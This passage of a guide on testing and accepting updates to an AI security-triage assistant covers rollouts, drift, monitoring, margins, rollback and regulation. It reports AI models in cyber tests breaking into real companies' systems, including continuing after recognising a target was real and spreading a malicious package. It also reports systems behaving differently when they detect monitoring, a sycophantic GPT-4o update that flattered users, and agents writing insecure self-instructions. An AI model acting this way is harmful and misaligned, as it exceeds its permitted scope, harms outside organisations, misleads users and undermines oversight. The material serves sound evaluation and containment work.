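In a gradual rollout, version B makes real decisions for a small share of alerts, and the company increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a shadow run, this shows how analysts respond to version B's reports and whether other software can read its output. Starting with a small share also limits the damage if version B makes mistakes. The company should send all alerts from one computer to the same version, because splitting the traces of a single intrusion between versions could hide it from both.

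Suppose version B handles 5% of alerts for two weeks, or 7,000 alerts in total. It should flag about 223 of them, while version A would have flagged about 153, so the company would almost certainly notice the extra workload. But the 7,000 alerts include only 14 intrusions. Version B would miss 0.6 of these on average and version A 0.7, a difference too small to detect.

Shadow runs have the same difficulty when attacks are rare. With one intrusion a day, a 30-day shadow run would have a 48% chance of including none of the attacks that version B loses. If a type of attack arrives about once a month at random, a two-week trial has a 63% chance of missing it.

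Attacks also come in bursts. Ndichu and Ozawa divided another of their alert streams into ten consecutive parts of about equal size. Four parts contained 5,678 of the 5,721 attack-related alerts, and four others contained none. A trial during one of the parts without attacks could not have measured recall. A clean trial is therefore good evidence that version B runs properly, but the evidence about rare attacks has to come from the test suite and injected attacks.

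### A change in the alerts or in the model

If version A suddenly flags 250 harmless alerts a day instead of 200, either the model or the alerts may have changed. A change in what a system receives, called input drift, can raise the false positive rate even if the assistant treats every kind of alert as before. Suppose the assistant wrongly flags 1% of harmless cloud alerts and 4% of harmless email alerts. If a third of the harmless alerts concern email, the overall rate is 2%. If that share rises to half, the rate becomes 2.5%, and analysts get about 50 more false alarms a day. Measuring the rate separately for each log source would reveal the cause.

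The company can separate the two explanations by rerunning the stored test suite, as it already does to look for silent changes. If the verdicts on these fixed inputs stay the same while live results change, the alerts are the likely cause.

The company's own staff may have caused the input drift. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how maintainers narrow detection rules to suppress false alarms. The excluded alerts never reach the assistant, so its precision may improve while the company detects fewer attacks.

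A harder case is concept drift, in which similar alerts come to mean something different. Logins from a contractor's network might be harmless until an intruder takes over that network. Ndichu and Ozawa warn that a shift in a classifier's scores does not establish that this has happened. Someone has to label recent alerts to find out.

### What NIST found about monitoring

These problems go well beyond security. NIST published its report AI 800-4 on monitoring AI systems in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, base it on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories:

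| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

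The triage assistant needs at least the first four categories. Missed intrusions fall under functionality, delays under operations, analysts' trust in its reports under human factors, and hidden instructions under security.

Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and declining performance as a barrier under functionality. Another is the lack of reliable correct answers, known as ground truth, because labels from live use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants also wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review.

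Deceptive behaviour is the only barrier specific to security. A system that detects monitoring may behave differently as a result. Other security problems, such as unclear procedures for reporting incidents, appear among the challenges common to all categories.

The report doesn't prescribe how often to monitor, but it documents participants' disagreements on the question. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether new evaluations should follow a fixed schedule or particular events.

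How often the example company should measure depends partly on how quickly each kind of evidence accumulates. It can check the number of flags every day, because 219 a day are enough to reveal a large change. A weekly recall estimate from the random audit would be pointless, since the audit finds about one miss a month. It is more reasonable to estimate recall monthly from injected attacks, with an extra round after each update.

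### When a test harms someone else

Testing can itself cause a security incident, especially if an AI agent plays the attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access.

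The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the system was real but continued.
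- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

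The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had detected the activity. Spot checks would probably have missed it too, because a random review of 1% of the runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six involved.

Anthropic names several precautions that could have helped, including checking every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so the fact that the newest model stopped is weak evidence that later models will stop too.

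A company that uses attack agents should therefore enforce the limits outside the model:

- Block outgoing connections at the network level, and try to connect from every machine the agent can reach before each test.
- Allow connections only to listed targets, and give fictional companies addresses under a reserved ending such as ".test", which can't belong to a real website.
- Use temporary credentials and invented data.
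- Tell the agent truthfully which systems it may attack.
- Monitor the test as it runs, with a person ready to stop it, and review the network logs afterwards even if the agent failed.

These limits conflict with the aim of testing in live operation, because an agent inside the production network can reach real systems. It is safer to run only scripted attacks in production and to confine agents that choose their own steps to an isolated copy of the network.

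## Deciding whether to accept an update

The example company now has evidence from its test suite, hired testers and live operation, but it can still make the wrong choice. If it switches to version B, the new model may have faults that no test revealed. If it keeps its current model, new attacks may defeat that model more often, and the provider will eventually retire it.

### Comparing the two risks

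Suppose a new version would save a company $1,000 a day in fees. Testing it for two weeks before switching would then cost $14,000 in lost savings. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a fault in the new version makes it miss three more intrusions a day, at an average cost of $5,000 each. The fault would cost $15,000 a day until someone noticed it.

If the company switched at once and took 30 days to notice the fault, the expected cost would be 10% × 30 × $15,000, or $45,000. Two weeks of testing would be cheaper, provided the tests found the fault. If the company would notice the fault within two days, the expected cost would be at most $3,000, and it should switch at once. The 10% is a guess, but the company can measure how quickly it notices faults, which is often enough to decide whether to test first.

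A company that keeps a pinned version until a replacement passes its tests knows roughly which attacks its current assistant misses. It can compensate, for example by sending more alerts of a certain kind to analysts. It doesn't yet know the new version's weak spots. In security this is a good argument for waiting, because switching back after a breach doesn't recover a stolen database.

A company that follows the latest version gets improvements sooner, and some are large. In the competition-based test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 was much harder to hijack than Fable 5, which was released only 12 weeks earlier. Switching often also gives a team practice, while a team that has used one version for a year may have to relearn the process when that version is 60 days from retirement.

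Following the latest version is safe only if the company can quickly roll back to the previous version, and it won't roll back until it notices a problem. Errors and overloaded analysts are obvious within a day, but missed attacks can take longer to notice. Staging attacks can shorten that delay, though only for the types of attack the company thinks to stage. If it stages ten credential theft attacks a day and rolls back after three misses in one day, it has a 74% chance of catching version B's weakness on the first day. The chance of a false alarm with version A is about 1% a day.

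| Situation | Better policy |
|---|---|
| Nobody checks most of the system's decisions | Hold until tests pass |
| The system can take actions that are hard to undo | Hold until tests pass |
| People check every output before using it | Follow, with fast rollback |
| Attackers already exploit a weakness that the update fixes | Follow after a short test |
| The vendor offers no pinned version | Follow, and test the product continuously |

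The triage assistant belongs in the first row, because nobody reads most of the alerts it closes. But the company can't keep using version A forever. If the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring it, and the company needs two weeks for tests and 30 days for a shadow run, only 16 days are left to fix any problems. The company should therefore start testing a likely replacement when the provider releases one.

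### Setting the margin

Accepting any loss of performance, as a non-inferiority margin allows, makes sense only if the update brings some other benefit, such as lower fees or continued support. Dividing that benefit by the cost of lost recall gives the margin:

Recall margin = daily benefit of switching / (intrusions per day × cost of a missed intrusion)

The table assumes a benefit of $1,000 a day and 20 intrusions a day. The last column shows how many test attacks the company needs for a version exactly as good as version A to pass 80% of the time. It assumes the two versions differ on 5.8% of attacks, as versions A and B did.

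| Average cost of a missed intrusion | Recall margin | Test attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 2 points | about 1,100 |
| $5,000 | 1 point | about 4,500 |
| $50,000 | 0.1 points | about 450,000 |

With only 500 attacks and a two-point margin, an equally good version would pass about 46% of the time. Collecting more cases is better than widening the margin until more updates pass, which only hides the risk. If a missed attack costs $50,000, no realistic suite is large enough, and the company has to rely more on other controls that limit the damage.

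The same calculation works for false alarms. Each costs $10 to read, so one extra percentage point on the false positive rate costs about $1,000 a day. Unless the company hires more analysts, the limit is 0.2 points above version A's rate, because the analysts can read only 240 alerts a day and version A already flags 219. They run out of time once the false positive rate exceeds about 2.2%. Cost alone would allow a margin of one point.

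The company should also add the two costs together, because an update that worsened both recall and false alarms by the full one-point margin would cost $2,000 a day for a benefit of $1,000.

### Separate limits for some slices

An overall margin doesn't account for how much damage each attack does, and it is reliable only if the mix of attacks stays the same. If attackers discover that the assistant is bad at recognising stolen passwords, they can use them more often, and the average from last month's mix would no longer apply.

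The company therefore needs separate limits for a few slices, such as credential theft and attacks on critical servers. At the same flip rate, a five-point margin requires about 180 cases per slice, so the 40 existing credential theft cases are too few.

For smaller slices, the company can use a simple warning rule, such as investigating any slice of 40 cases in which losses exceed gains by four or more. If nothing has changed, a slice has about a 1% chance of triggering this rule by luck, and 20 such slices have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. That rate is acceptable if an alarm prompts analysts to read the lost cases and doesn't automatically block the update.

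### Small losses that add up

The gradual decline described earlier can more than double the number of missed intrusions, even if each of six updates lowers the detection rate by only one point, which is within the two-point margin.

| Update | Recall | Change from the previous version | Change from version A | Intrusions missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 95% | – | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | 94% | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
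| 2 | 93% | −1 | −2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 92% | −1 | −3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 91% | −1 | −4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 90% | −1 | −5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 89% | −1 | −6 | 2.2 |

A larger test suite doesn't solve this problem. The two-point test accepts a version only if the results rule out a loss of two points or more. With 500 attacks, the results are so uncertain that a version that loses one point would pass only about 15% of the time. With 4,500 attacks, the results are precise enough that it would pass about 80% of the time.

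Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference, here version A, solves this problem. With a two-point margin against version A, the second update would almost certainly fail, and the third would be well outside the margin.

A fixed reference can become too lenient. If a later version reaches 98%, subsequent updates could lower the score by almost five points without breaching a two-point limit against version A. The company could switch the reference to whichever version has scored highest, but the highest of many measured scores is usually partly luck. A sensible compromise is to choose a new reference once a year and measure it again on fresh cases.

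### An update that passed the wrong tests

A carefully chosen margin is useless if the test measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update before launch. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided to launch based on the users' response.

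That response was poor evidence because people often like flattery, so sycophancy could raise the score that was supposed to justify the release. OpenAI thinks training had a similar problem. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it published no experiment separating the causes.

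Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy. But a written rule can't stop a release unless a test checks whether the model follows it and someone has the authority to act on the result. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

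A SOC could make the same mistake by asking analysts which version they prefer. They may prefer the one that sends fewer alerts, even if it also reports fewer real intrusions. Their opinions are still useful. If an experienced analyst says version B's reports feel careless, the company should look for a measurable fault before dismissing the complaint.

OpenAI finished rolling out a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could see the fault themselves. The triage assistant's users can't see the attacks it misses, so the company can't expect to discover a bad update that quickly.

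### Which tests to run after which change

The tests an update needs depend on what changed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes running quick tests of individual parts, such as the guardrail, on every code change, and a fixed regression suite whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. Zhou developed this approach for clinical research software, so the table adapts it to the triage assistant.

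| Change | Tests before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full suite with results by slice, hidden instructions, readability of the output by other software |
| Software library | Output format, tool calls and error handling, then a few dozen alerts through the whole system |
| Guardrail | Known and new attacks, harmless alerts that look like attacks, what happens to blocked alerts |
| Tools or permissions | Attempts at forbidden actions, approval steps |
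| Retrieved documents | Whether the assistant finds the right document, cases that depend on local knowledge |
| Model | Everything above, case-by-case comparison with the old version, then a shadow run |

The triage suite costs about $50 to run, so the company can run it after every change. It has to be more selective about expensive tests, such as several days of attacks by hired testers, which a new model justifies but a library update usually doesn't.

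Zhou also recommends deciding in advance what each test result will lead to, such as blocking the release or requiring another review, and having different people build and approve the system. Without such rules, a team under pressure can find a reason to treat a failed test as an exception.

### Rollback and records

OpenAI first reduced the harm by changing GPT-4o's system prompt late on Sunday, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. A company that wants to be able to roll back needs:

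- a previous version that the provider still serves, or a second model that has already passed the tests
- the complete old configuration, because the old model with the new prompt may be a combination that nobody has tested
- written triggers, such as a limit on unread alerts or missed staged attacks
- a person on duty with the authority to switch back
- a rehearsal, with the time it took.

Switching back to version A leaves version B's decisions in place. If version B ran for three days, it closed about 29,000 alerts. Based on the test results, one or two of those would be intrusions that version A would have flagged. The company should run version A on the stored alerts and have analysts read the ones it flags.

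Anything that the new version wrote into the assistant's memory or its store of past incidents also survives a rollback. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that revise their own instructions. Test tasks with faulty security certificates led the system to add an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after more rounds on clean tests. The example company's assistant doesn't revise its own instructions, but engineers can also leave a harmful instruction in a prompt. A rollback should therefore restore saved copies of the prompts and stored data as well as the model.

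For each decision, the company should record:

- the full configuration before and after the change, with dates
- the versions of the test suite and the grader
- every output and its grade, so that later versions can be compared case by case
- the margins and slice limits, with proof that the team set them before the test
- known weaknesses, exceptions, and the name of the person who approved them.

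Official guidance on such records is still developing. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may update its log management advice to cover events in a model's lifecycle, the origin of its components and forensic evidence. A company that waits for the final guidance before keeping these records may be unable to determine later which model closed an alert.

### What official texts require or advise

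NIST's guidance on testing is voluntary. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a draft dated 30 January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft's intended readers include companies that deploy AI as well as developers. ANSI (2026), the American standards body, describes a separate draft framework that gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations.

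NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, completed its first document on good practice in July 2026. The document excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial testing and the evaluation of agents (NAAIMES, 2026). These are among the hardest parts of deciding whether to accept an update to a security assistant.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers security tools. It deals with protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. In November 2026, the web page for the profile, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the draft as under review. The new title follows an executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead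 of "artificial intelligence".

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to monitor them after sale, and Article 26 requires the companies that use them to monitor their operation. Providers must also repeat the conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

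The triage assistant is probably not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security tool that evaluates employees' behaviour could still fall under the Act's rules on employment. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, so most companies have time to prepare. Many security tools will never need a legal assessment after a model update.

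### The decision on version B

Suppose the example company set three limits before it tested version B, based on a missed intrusion costing $5,000.

| Limit | Result for version B | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of at most 2.2% | 3% | Fail |
| No loss of recall greater than one point | Between a loss of 1.1 and a gain of 3.1 points | Narrow fail |
| Fewer than four net losses among 40 credential theft cases | 12 | Fail |

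The company should keep version A for now. Version B fails only narrowly on overall recall, but it would overload the analysts, and its worse results on credential theft are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Version B is better at recognising other attacks, so the company should try to fix its weaknesses. Engineers can revise the prompt using the open test cases, then run the final test on hidden cases, including at least 180 credential theft cases if they can find that many. Alternatively, the company could send credential theft alerts to version A and everything else to version B. On the existing suite, this would catch 492 of 500 attacks, or 98.4%. That figure is probably optimistic, because the company would have chosen the split after seeing the results. The combination would also need a lower false positive rate, and it would work only until version A is retired.

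If the company were notified that its current model was being retired, it would have to compare version B with other available models or with having no assistant. Without an assistant, analysts who read 240 randomly chosen alerts a day would find one intrusion every two days. With version B, the same analysts would find 14 or 15 intrusions a day, or about 19 if the company paid for another 13 hours of analysts' time each day. If no other model had passed by the deadline, the company should accept version B, pay for those hours, and use conventional detection rules to send the most suspicious logins directly to analysts.
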